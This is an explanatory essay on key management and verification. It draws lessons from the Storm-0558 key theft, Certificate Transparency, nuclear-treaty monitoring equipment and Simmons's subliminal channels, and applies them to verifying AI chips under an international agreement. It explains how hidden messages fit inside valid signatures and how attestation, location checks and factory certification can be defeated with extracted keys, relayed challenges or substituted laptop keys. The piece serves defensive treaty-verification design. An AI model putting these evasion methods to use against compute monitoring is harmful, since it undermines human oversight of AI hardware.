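In its first explanation, quoted in TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, Microsoft said that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory. The intruders had supposedly found that file through an engineer's account. Microsoft conceded in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that it no longer had logs showing the theft, and called this the most probable route.

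In March 2024 Microsoft added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated but could not establish how the group had obtained the key. As Lawfare recounts, the board criticised Microsoft for being unwilling to admit that it did not know, even though it had already learned that most of its 2023 account was wrong.

A log of every copy and export of Microsoft's signing key, kept for longer than two years, might have shown how the key leaked. A log of every token that Microsoft's systems signed would have exposed the forgeries, since any token that a mail server accepted but no Microsoft system had issued must be forged. A log inside an HSM cannot detect them alone, because a thief with a copy of the key can sign elsewhere without leaving an entry, so somebody has to compare the log with the signatures found in use.

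### Public logs

That comparison is easier if the log is public and its operator cannot rewrite it without being detected. Web browsers rely on such logs for certificates, through a system called Certificate Transparency. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. The operator signs and publishes that final hash, which would change if any old entry were changed.

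The structure keeps proofs short. To show that a certificate is in a log with a million entries, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the signed hashes they receive.

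The same method works for firmware. If Example Chips logs the hash of every firmware version it signs, an entry that its engineers don't recognise is evidence of a stolen or misused key. Google keeps a public log of this kind for its Pixel phones.

A log does not stop a thief with a stolen key from making a false signature, and it will not include that signature unless the thief submits it. Chrome and Safari deal with this by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging. A chip could reject firmware on the same basis, which would force the thief to log the false signature where the chip's maker can see it. The maker would still find out only after the signature was made, and perhaps after the firmware was running.

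Somebody also has to look, and nobody spotted eMudhra's weak keys for nearly 18 months even though the certificates were public.

### Signing in a factory

A company could sign firmware much as ICANN signs root keys, because firmware releases are very important, happen only a few times a year, and can wait a day. Developers who need dozens of signed builds a day can use a separate test key, as long as no finished product accepts it.

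Factories certify too many chips for a quorum of officers to approve each one. The root HSMs sign about 36 sets of keys a year, whereas Nvidia is estimated to have shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, or about 11,000 a day, and each needs at least one certificate. A factory CA's HSM therefore has to stay active and answer requests from other machines. Officers may have been present when it was switched on, but after that, whoever controls those machines can request signatures.

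The division of work at the DNS root, where ICANN signs Verisign's keys for one quarter at a time, suggests a partial remedy. Each factory CA could serve for only one month's production, with officers certifying the next one at a witnessed ceremony. The officers could also set the HSM to stop after a fixed number of signatures until they returned to authorize more. A thief who got into the factory network could then obtain only a limited number of false certificates.

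Comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips that passed testing would reveal any surplus certificates. It would not detect a worker who removed one working chip from the line and submitted a key from a laptop in its place, because the totals would still match.

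## What nuclear arms control learned about trusting another party's monitoring equipment

Everyone at a root-key ceremony wants the key to be sound, but states that monitor each other's weapons cannot assume that everyone wants the monitoring equipment to work properly. A state hosting a foreign instrument may want to falsify the readings, and the state that installed it may want to use it for spying. American weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since about 1970, first for stations that detect nuclear tests and later for instruments that inspectors point at warheads.

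### A seismometer on the other side's territory

Suppose the United States wants to know whether the Soviet Union is testing bombs underground. It installs a seismometer there, and the readings travel home over lines that the Soviet side controls. Arms-control specialists call the state being watched the host and the state doing the watching the monitor. They correspond to the Prover and the Verifier. Each party has its own worry:

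- The monitor fears that the host will replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day.
- The host fears that the instrument will send out more than ground tremors.
- Other states, which may have to judge an accusation, fear that one side invented the data, or that several parties did so together.

If the instrument encrypts everything, the monitor is satisfied, but the host cannot tell what is leaving the country. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on ways to let the host read the data without being able to forge it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a version with a single secret key. In one example, the instrument adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits. The monitor decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A host that made up a message without the key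 would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of having it accepted.

With the key, the host could inspect the message, but it could also forge one. The monitor therefore hands over each key only after the message has gone through, when anything hidden in it has already left the country. Simmons notes that this may be an unacceptable risk with a long message. A secret key also doesn't let other states verify that the data is genuine, since the monitor has the key too and could have written the data itself.

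Public-key signatures solve the host's problem. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a seismometer with a tamper-proof module that signs each block of data and sends it to both governments and perhaps the United Nations. The host can read and check every block but cannot forge one, because the private key is inside the module.

But the monitor supplied the module and may have kept a copy of the key, which would let it forge evidence of an explosion. In his 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons solves this by chaining several authentication systems so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In effect, the host, the monitor and a third state each add a signing unit, and a record counts only if all three signatures are valid. Any two parties that conspired would still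 lack the third's key. A host also couldn't disown an embarrassing record by publishing its own private key, because the other signatures would still be valid.

Simmons called this a complete technical solution. It is complete only under the paper's opening assumption that deception can take place only in the data, because a rigged sensor's false readings would still be signed three times.

### Messages hidden in a valid signature

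Simmons also found that a host could read every word of a message and still miss part of it. In his simplest example, the instrument has two secret keys, and both produce ciphertexts that the host's public key decrypts to the same message. A toy version uses squares. To sign the reading 16, the instrument supplies a number whose square leaves 16 after division by 33:

4² mod 33 = 16

7² mod 33 = 16

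Both signatures are valid. If the monitor knows that the instrument uses 4 for "no" and 7 for "yes", the signature carries one secret bit, and the reading itself contains nothing suspicious. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In practice, a much larger number would replace 33, and the host could not find the second signature without factoring it.

Signature schemes that use a random number offer far more room, because the instrument can put a message where the random number should be. Take the toy system with powers of 5 from the previous section, and give the instrument the private key 3. To sign the reading 16 with the "random" number 9, it first calculates 5⁹ mod 23 = 11. It then needs a second number that makes the following sum come out at 16, and 3 does so:

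(3 × 11) + (9 × 3) = 60, and 60 mod 22 = 16

The signature is the pair 11 and 3. The host can check it with the public key, 5³ mod 23 = 10, and finds nothing wrong:

10¹¹ × 11³ mod 23 = 3, and 5¹⁶ mod 23 = 3

Anyone who knows the private key can solve the same sum for the missing 9. Simmons showed that this method can hide a message as long as the open one, so it sends hidden data much faster than trying signatures until a few bits happen to match. The fast channel works only if the recipient has the private key, so a host has a strong reason to insist that the monitor never had it.

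*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a plan that the United States considered in 1978. The Soviet Union was to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos contained them, and the messages would have needed signatures that the Americans could not forge. Ten hidden bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so even a narrow channel could have revealed a missile's position. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that the US National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, and that a reader familiar with Cold War missiles doubted the background story. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, so the historical details deserve caution, although the mathematics does not depend on them.

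### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the closest working equivalent to Simmons's system. Its network is to have 337 stations, which detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members. With a shared secret key, any state able to check the data could also have forged it.

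Signatures protect the commands sent to stations as well as the data stations send back. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos proposed signing commands because a false command might interfere with a station as effectively as false data. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), Sandia engineers signed both data and commands, and remotely ordered a station to replace its key pair.

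The fullest account of how such keys are managed is by Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*. They do not name the organisation, but it is very probably the CTBTO. It began the project in 1999, has sensors underground, under the sea and in the air, and bought its certificate system from Baltimore Technologies, whose product was called UniCERT. The CTBTO still had UniCERT certificates in 2026. A new station received its key as follows:

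1. A team at the site had the station generate a key pair and watched the process.
2. If satisfied, the team sent the public key to a key management centre in messages that the observers signed.
3. Authorised officials at the centre checked those signatures and looked for other evidence that the observers had been at the site.
4. Once a minimum number of officials approved, the CA certified the key.

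The quorum was a procedural rule. The designers had considered enforcing it with threshold signing, but no practical version existed for DSA, the signature algorithm they wanted. Several governments preferred DSA to RSA because they did not want to spread a technology that could also encrypt messages. However, DSA descends from the scheme with the wide subliminal channel, so its signatures can carry secret messages.

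Some detectors deep underground or on the seabed could not produce a standard certificate request, which includes proof that the sender has the private key. Instead, people on site read the raw public key from the device and vouched for it. This served the same purpose as the HMAC in Caliptra's factory process, but with better evidence, because the people vouching could see the device.

The system treats missing data as a warning. A host that cuts a station's connection leaves a gap that it cannot fill with an old recording, because each message contains information that exposes a replay. Opening the equipment triggers an alert. One weakness was that a station without an up-to-date revocation list might obey someone whose authority had been withdrawn. The designers wanted to require two people to issue the same command, but had not yet implemented this.

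This took a lot of work. At least six contractors worked on the specifications, and only a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data when Crawford and Chadwick wrote. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, while those who did not understand it tended to think the effort was excessive. Crawford and Chadwick concluded that the trust came mainly from the number of people, stations and countries involved, which the organisation had before it began signing data.

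People at the stations still handle keys. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a three-day course in April 2026, taught operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. That month, the CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited companies to replace the central system, including its HSMs, by 31 October and support the new one until the end of 2031. Suppliers must come from states that have signed the treaty. The CTBTO gives the technical requirements only to bidders who sign a non-disclosure agreement, so it is much less open about its key system than ICANN is about the internet's root key.

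### Equipment for inspecting warheads

Unlike seismic readings, measurements of a warhead cannot be shared with everyone, because its gamma rays can reveal the composition of the plutonium and other measurements can reveal the shape of the parts. Inspectors therefore use an information barrier, an enclosure of shielding and electronics that takes the full measurement and shows only a simple result, such as a green light if the object matches the declaration and a red one if it does not.

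The host and the monitor both have to trust the measurement equipment. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) uses "certification" for the process that assures the host that no secret escapes, and "authentication" for the process that assures the monitor that the equipment's green light is accurate. Neither term has its usual cryptographic meaning here, and certification does not involve a certificate authority. The host normally insists on complete confidence because it cannot take back a leaked secret, while the monitor may settle for somewhat less.

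*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes two assurances the monitor needs: that the hardware and software report accurately, and that the data came from that equipment at the right time and were not altered afterwards. Signatures work well for the second but do very little to show that the equipment reports accurately. The information barrier makes accuracy harder to establish because it hides the measurements that would reveal a fault.

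One remedy is to design the equipment jointly from simple parts, so that neither side has to accept the other's finished product. Random selection then guards against tampering during manufacture. Suppose the host builds ten identical detectors, and the monitor picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has altered one detector, it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the one in use. If the host has altered two or more, the monitor takes at least one of them home. The host therefore has at most a 10% chance of cheating undetected, provided the monitor's laboratory can recognise an altered detector.

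The random selection of detectors has to come before the measurement. Once a detector has been near a real warhead, the host may refuse to let it leave because its memory could contain secrets.

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead inspection in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two governments wanted to know whether its inspectors could verify a dismantling without learning how to build a bomb. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in June 2009, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and British specialists playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and a jointly designed detector with an information barrier checked for the cobalt. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how to let foreign inspectors into a high-security nuclear site.

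The exercises suggested that a state without nuclear weapons could usefully contribute to verification. Inspectors could use seals, tags and repeated measurements to track the declared object through its dismantling with considerable confidence. They could not confirm that it had been a genuine weapon at the start, because their records began when the host presented a closed container and declared its contents.

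### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

An AI chip combines the difficulties of both kinds of equipment. It sends signed reports to a distant party, as a seismic station does, and like a warhead detector, it handles material that its owner will not show to inspectors, such as model weights and customers' data.

| | Test-ban station | Warhead detector | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for | Monitoring | Inspection | Commercial computing |
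| Number in use | Hundreds | A few per inspection | Millions |
| How the inspecting side gets the result | Signed data, sent abroad | A light in the room | Signed report, sent abroad |
| What the host wants to hide | Little in the readings | The weapon's design | Models, data and customers |

Which side has more reason to worry depends on who made the chip. An American accelerator in a Chinese data centre resembles a seismometer that the monitor supplied, so China would have reason to worry about hidden messages. Caliptra's elliptic-curve signatures are 96 bytes long, and a dishonest chip could hide up to 48 bytes in each. Leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take about 21 billion signatures, or more than two centuries of hourly reports from 10,000 chips, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single signature. If China had made the chip, the Verifier would have more reason to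 worry.

Some of the institutional methods should carry over. A proposal in War on the Rocks for an AI agreement would have a jointly governed secretariat collect authenticated records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong, much as the CTBTO gathers data for its members. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation also persuaded some contractors to place their source code in escrow so that it could be reviewed if necessary. Chip companies that refuse to publish their firmware might accept a similar arrangement.

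### Where it fails

AI chips are far more complex than the equipment used to monitor arms control treaties. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors. *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* (Brotz and Hymel, 2016) reports the conventional wisdom that authentication gets harder as equipment becomes more complex, so the processor may look like the hardest part of a monitoring system to trust. The paper is about processors chosen for treaty work, where the parties can ask for something simpler. A company selling AI chips cannot remove most of the circuitry to suit an inspector.

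Cost is another obstacle. States can afford to dismantle nine detectors to use one, but AI accelerators cost $30,000 each, so states could take apart only a small random sample of them.

The timing is also much worse for AI chips. Observers can be present when a monitoring station generates its key, but an AI chip receives its identity secret in a factory, perhaps years before a treaty exists. A Verifier who arrives later is in the same position as the inspectors in Norway. Seals and records can show what has happened to the chip since the Verifier arrived, but not whether somebody copied its key before then.

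Arms control can also draw on evidence from outside the monitoring equipment. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so a false record from one station would conflict with records from other stations. A computation inside a data centre leaves far less trace abroad, so a Verifier would have to rely much more heavily on the chips' own reports.

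## How treaty parties could check the keys in AI chips

When a data centre checks its Nvidia chips today, Nvidia supplies almost every part of the check. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, has each GPU attest daily or on demand. Nvidia says a program on the host computer collects the signed measurements and sends them to the company's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Customers can see what the program collects because its source code is public, but Nvidia provides the root of trust, the reference values and the verdict.

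On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, with the aim of catching smuggling. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive was due before Congress the day after the announcement to answer questions about advanced chips reaching China, and that the company had previously opposed tighter controls.

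The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia shipped about 40 times that many in 2023 alone, by the estimate quoted earlier. The service's attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, so the inventory can list Hopper chips such as the H100 without a signed check.

Nvidia explains how the service checks firmware but not how it locates a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, in which servers at known places challenge the chip and time its reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method depends on the chip's identity key. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Singapore and ships the chip elsewhere, an ordinary computer in Singapore can still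 use the key to reply on time. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue and think existing chips probably could not protect their keys from the most capable states.

US export controls can reasonably rely on Nvidia because the US government has legal power over the company. Under a treaty, China might have to verify American data centres, and it would then be relying on a company that answers to the government it was checking.

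### China's objections

China has said publicly that it distrusts Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips.

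Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. That concern had a public basis, since two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The claim that the H20 already contained such functions relied on the unnamed experts rather than any published test of the chip.

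Nvidia denied that it could remotely access or control its chips. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers run with their knowledge and consent.

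The 2026 requirement does not contradict the denial, because Fleet Intelligence is software and Nvidia says its host program cannot change the computer's settings. However, neoclouds outside the United States could refuse Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and will no longer be able to under the requirement.

Both governments would need evidence from the H20's design and manufacture to settle whether it has a backdoor. Nvidia would deny having one whether or not it existed, and a Chinese laboratory that tested the chip without finding one could not rule out a function that waits for a secret command.

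### Three proposals

Baker and colleagues consider how states could come to trust the security features of AI chips even if they distrust the designer. The designer would disclose the relevant parts of the design, and the Verifier would confirm that real chips match it, search the design for weaknesses and have them fixed. To compare a chip with its design, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, scans each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit. A match shows only that the factory built what the designer disclosed, so the Verifier also has to look for backdoors in the design.

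The two sides would produce joint reference values for firmware by emulating a correct start-up together, on hardware that keeps the Prover's code private, and recording the hashes. Baker and colleagues consider much of this programme technically ambitious, and the industry's record supports their caution. Security researchers told them that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products, and an Intel report they cite counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's roots of trust and confidential-computing features.

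Scher and Thiergart would begin with physical inspection, which needs no new chips. States would declare their AI data centres, register every chip, and let inspectors count samples and install cameras. Developing chips that protect their keys better would take at least two more years, including time to test them and to convince each side that the other had not planted a backdoor. Replacing much of the existing stock would take more than another year. A government that wanted to rely on secure chips in 2030 would therefore have to start by about 2027.

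The third proposal, flexHEG, comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It adds a small "guarantee processor", ideally with an open-source design, to each AI chip. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If anyone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs its reports. The parties would also monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and processors.

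Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. Either the owner alone or a group of states could have the power to approve updates. If several states had to approve each update, one of them could shut down everyone's chips by withholding its approval. A longer interval between updates would give diplomats more time but leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

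### Four ways to hold the keys

A treaty has to settle who certifies the chips and who signs their firmware. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Forged chips | Malicious firmware | Dishonest designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national root | The state that controls the root can certify them | The same state can have it signed | No protection |
| Both parties endorse each chip | A forger needs both signatures | Blocked if the chip demands both signatures | Little protection without inspection |
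| Jointly held threshold CA | A forger needs enough shares of the key | Blocked if the parties share the firmware key too | Little protection without inspection |
| Separate security processor | A forger needs a key from a vetted processor | The processor may report or block it | Protects the reporting key, but the AI chip may still conceal work |

Nvidia's customers now have a single national root. This arrangement works against smugglers and thieves. It could also work for a Verifier whose own government controls the root, but it fails when the government that controls the root is the Prover.

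In the second arrangement, each chip has one identity key and two certificates, one from each party's CA. Each party's Verifier accepts the chip only if that party's CA has certified it. Either party can withdraw its certificate without asking the other. A stolen CA key does much less damage, because a forged chip would have only one of the two certificates. But the second certificate adds evidence only if the party issuing it has seen the chip. If the Chinese CA signed a list of public keys emailed by an American factory, the factory could include false keys.

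A threshold CA issues a single certificate, which no party can sign alone. Remote parties can check it with ordinary software, and if the treaty parties share the firmware-signing key in the same way, the chip needs room for only one key hash. This makes a threshold CA the easiest form of joint control to fit into an existing design. However, if both treaty parties must take part, either can stop new chips from being certified, and losing one share makes the key unusable. Giving a third share to a neutral body, with any two shares enough to sign, solves both problems but lets the neutral body and one treaty party certify false chips without the other. A threshold signature doesn't show which shareholders made it, so the excluded party would need a separate record of who took part.

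Neither form of joint signing protects much against a dishonest designer. The signatures show that the parties approved a public key, but the designer could still have the matching private key.

The separate processor addresses this by keeping the reporting key outside the AI chip. The parties can choose a simple, slow chip, which is far easier to examine than an AI accelerator. But if the Verifier supplies the processor, the Prover has reason to fear spying. It is therefore more realistic for both sides to vet the design jointly and monitor the supply chain.

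The processor must also be attached to the right chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a genuine root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but with no control over the rest of it. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, describe a related problem they met in extending attestation to whole racks, which contain dozens of GPUs, processors and switches. The remote party needs proof that separate components belong to one system. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a component or relay the challenge to a different machine. A flexHEG enclosure would help by physically holding the processor and the AI chip together, but the AI chip's designer could still build in a hidden way to store results or disguise them as ordinary traffic.

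The best combination is probably a separate processor whose key both parties endorse. Existing chip designs have no such processor. For their identity keys, separate endorsements are better than a threshold CA because each party can act alone when it loses confidence. A threshold key suits firmware because a version should run only if both parties agree.

### A sequence of checks

The arrangement of keys is useful only if the keys reach the right chips. The following sequence combines the treaty proposals with remedies for the failures in earlier sections:

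1. The parties generate the CA and firmware-signing keys in a joint ceremony, using HSMs that both have examined.
2. Observers from both sides watch the factory provision the chips.
3. Inspectors read back the fuses and compare them with the agreed design.
4. Inspectors reconcile the numbers of good dies, scrapped dies and certificates. A die is a single chip on a wafer.
5. Laboratories take apart a random sample of finished chips.
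6. Both parties approve each firmware version before the chips will run it.
7. The parties revoke keys under rules they agreed in advance.

At the second step, observers need to control the machine's connections as well as watch it, for example by putting a recorder between the factory's tester and the rest of its network. Watching alone can miss the source of the keys. Estonian police staff renewed identity cards for five years without noticing that the keys came from a server. If each chip generates its own secret, nothing much longer than a certificate request has to leave the chip, so a longer message would be suspicious.

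A dishonest designer could also learn the secret without a message, by building a random number generator whose output it can predict. To guard against this, each party could feed its own random number into the chip, which would mix them all into the secret. Each party should connect its own equipment directly to the chip, because a factory machine that passed the numbers along could keep copies. Observers would also need to confirm that the chip actually mixes in the numbers. In a design such as Caliptra, they could do this only by inspecting the circuit, because the chip hashes the secret before deriving the key, so the public key doesn't reveal whether the numbers were mixed in.

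The best time for inspectors to read the fuses is after the factory has locked the identity secret but before it closes the test port. They can then check every public value, such as the firmware key hashes, the debug settings and the minimum firmware versions, without being able to read the secret. They should use a tester that both parties have examined, since the factory's own machine could display the expected values regardless of what the chip contained. Because a Caliptra owner can change some fuses after delivery, inspectors would have to repeat part of this check in the data centre.

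### Matching certificates to chips

Suppose Example Chips processes 200 wafers in a month, each with 60 dies. Inspectors follow all 12,000 dies to the factory gate.

| What happened to the dies | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Started on wafers | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Scrapped at wafer test | 3,350 | 8,650 |
| Scrapped after packaging | 250 | 8,400 |
| Scrapped after receiving a certificate | 101 | 8,299 |
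| Taken for destructive testing | 299 | 8,000 |
| Shipped | 8,000 | 0 |

The factory sent 8,400 chips for certification, so the CA should have issued 8,400 certificates, but the counter in its HSM reads 8,437. According to the logs, 25 of the 37 extra certificates are duplicates that the CA issued after a network fault interrupted the first attempt. The other 12 contain public keys that don't belong to any chip in the lot. Somebody may have generated those keys on a laptop. The parties revoke those 12 certificates, the 25 duplicates and the 400 that belong to scrapped or sampled chips, which leaves 8,000 certificates for 8,000 chips.

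A factory could cheat and still make the totals agree. It could hide 12 working chips before certification, submit 12 laptop keys in their place, and overstate the number of chips scrapped after certification by 12. If inspectors asked to see the scrap, the factory could show them dead dies from an earlier stage. The certificate count would then be exactly 8,400.

Revoking the certificates of all scrapped chips defeats this trick, because the 12 laptop keys are on the scrap list. A simpler rule has the same effect. The Verifier accepts a key only after an inspector has seen a chip use it at the factory gate, and rejects every other certificate, even if the CA's signature is valid. The inspector puts the chip in a shielded box, sends it a nonce and checks the answer. Without the shielding, a dummy chip with a radio could pass the nonce to a laptop outside.

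The 12 hidden chips have no accepted keys, so they cannot pass attestation, but they can still compute. A Prover could use them in an undeclared data centre, where nobody would ask them to attest. Inspectors therefore need to count the scrap and watch the factory destroy it, starting with the dies that fail at wafer test, since a tester could label a good die as bad.

Reconciliation cannot reveal a copied key, because a chip would still pass the test at the gate if the factory had recorded its secret. Only the earlier steps, which control how the chip gets its secret, protect against copying.

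### How many chips to take apart

Destructive sampling looks for chips that the factory has built differently from the agreed design. If a fraction f of the chips is bad, one randomly chosen chip is good with probability 1 − f, and n chips are all good with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, that probability must be no higher than 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

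The table rounds each answer up to a whole chip and uses the earlier price of $30,000.

| Share of bad chips | Chips to take apart | Value of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $899 million |

If 0.1% of the chips were bad, inspectors who took apart only 299 would have about a 26% chance of finding a bad one. The formula assumes that the lot is much larger than the sample. In a lot of 10,000 with 10 bad chips, inspectors would need to take apart 2,588 chips, more than a quarter of the lot, instead of the 2,995 the formula gives.

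It also assumes that the laboratory always recognises a bad chip. If it missed half of them, the sample needed to detect a 1% share of bad chips would rise from 299 to 598. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning a different layer in each of 100 chips. This would work well if the designer had altered every chip, but otherwise it would make the laboratory more likely to miss bad chips. If only 1% of the chips were bad and each had one altered layer, the laboratory would have to pick a bad chip and also scan the right layer of it.

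The number of chips that must be scanned depends on how the cheating was done. Factories print circuits through patterned plates called masks, and a change to the masks alters every chip made with them, so one complete scan could reveal it. A large sample is necessary only if the factory mixes a few altered chips with good ones, which would probably require a second set of masks. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a mask change, because the company requires several approvals and keeps records. Whistleblowers could therefore supplement laboratory scans, although a government running the operation could limit how many people knew.

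The treaty's purpose should determine the smallest share that inspectors try to detect. In a year's production of 4 million chips, 0.1% is 4,000 chips, which might be enough for the kind of project that concerns Baker and colleagues. Taking apart 2,995 chips sampled from the whole year's production would cost $90 million in hardware, less than 0.1% of the value of the year's chips. If inspectors took 299 from every lot of 8,000, they would destroy about 150,000 chips a year, worth $4.5 billion. Sampling across all the lots is much cheaper, but it requires inspectors to choose the chips at random after the factory has finished them, as in the selection of warhead detectors.

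Sampling cannot replace reconciliation, because inspectors can sample only chips that exist. The certificates for the 12 laptop keys in the previous example belonged to no chip, so no sample would have found those keys. Even if inspectors had taken apart all 8,299 chips that remained after testing, every one might have matched the design.

### Approving firmware and revoking keys

Before approving firmware, each party should build it from the source code and compare hashes. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same file. If the hashes match, both parties know that the firmware they are signing was built from the code they reviewed. They then add the hash to the reference list and a public log.

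During joint review, a state that finds a flaw in the other side's firmware might approve the version, say nothing and use the flaw later. A rule about signatures cannot prevent this. Baker and colleagues suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, for small and narrowly defined parts of the system. They describe the method as labour-intensive but expect AI to make it cheaper. A proof would leave fewer flaws to hide, but it would not cover properties missing from the specification.

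The parties also need a deadline for reviewing security fixes, because if one party could delay a fix indefinitely, the other's chips would stay open to attack. The treaty could give a party 14 days to object with a stated technical reason, after which a neutral laboratory would decide. The chips would have to accept a fix signed with the laboratory's share of the signing key in place of the objecting party's, which is possible with a threshold key split among the two parties and the laboratory.

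For identity keys, the earlier rule that either side may suspend a key immediately is still the most workable. The treaty would also have to say who pays for the resulting inspections and how many keys one side may suspend at a time. Without a limit, a state could disrupt its rival by suspending thousands of uncompromised keys in the same week.

### Chips already in data centres

The first five steps apply to chips that factories have not yet finished. It is too late to rule out that keys in existing chips have been copied, but Scher and Thiergart think a registry, physical inspections and cameras could still bring many of these chips under control. These measures establish where the chips are without relying on their keys.

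Treaty parties could retrofit existing chips with a flexHEG device, whose processor would generate a new key in front of both parties. The history of the GPU's own key would then matter much less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Before installation, inspectors would have to find the chips and get physical access to each one. The retrofit also would not change the GPU's circuits, so any backdoor in them would remain.

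Chips that contain Caliptra may allow a cheaper partial repair if their owner fuses are still blank. Inspectors could supervise the burning of new owner values and register the resulting key immediately. Both sides would have to contribute to the values, as at the factory, because otherwise the Prover could keep a copy.

Otherwise the old chips become less important only as new ones outnumber them. If factories made as many checked chips each year as there were unchecked ones at the start, the unchecked chips would still be half the total after one year and a quarter after three, assuming no chips were retired. During that period a Verifier might treat attestations from old chips as leads to follow up, and rely on physical inspection for proof.

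### Trade secrets

Chip designs are among the most valuable secrets in the industry, and the checks would expose parts of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country do the checks under strong security. Baker and colleagues argue that exposing the designs may do less harm than expected, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs and outside scrutiny would make the products more secure. The argument about theft would not convince a company whose designs had not leaked, and a government that restricts chip exports to a rival is unlikely to share the designs with it.

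Inspectors could limit the disclosure by scanning only the security processor and its connections to the rest of the chip. That would keep the design of the parts that make an accelerator fast secret, and would take much less laboratory time. But inspectors would miss a backdoor elsewhere on the chip, even one that could read the security processor's memory. This tradeoff is another reason to prefer a separate processor with a public design. The owner would have little to hide in it, and the parties could choose one with no commercial value.

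Companies would also need protection from each other, since an inspector might later work for a competitor. The parties could keep the scans in a joint laboratory, let staff take away only a list of differences from the agreed design, and destroy the scans afterwards.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

States could avoid many of these difficulties by relying less on AI chips' own keys. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of separate device, network taps that copy random samples of the data passing between chips or servers, and analog sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The Verifier compares these samples and measurements with the work the Prover has declared. It can also rerun short pieces of that work on trusted computers to check the declared results.

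The case for such devices is strong because installers can add some of them to existing data centres, and engineers can design them for security without slowing down a commercial product. A power sensor is also far simpler than a GPU, so both sides can examine it more thoroughly. One sensor per 72-GPU rack would mean about 56,000 sensors for 4 million GPUs. The sensors need signing keys too, but the parties could apply the whole sequence of checks to them from the first unit.

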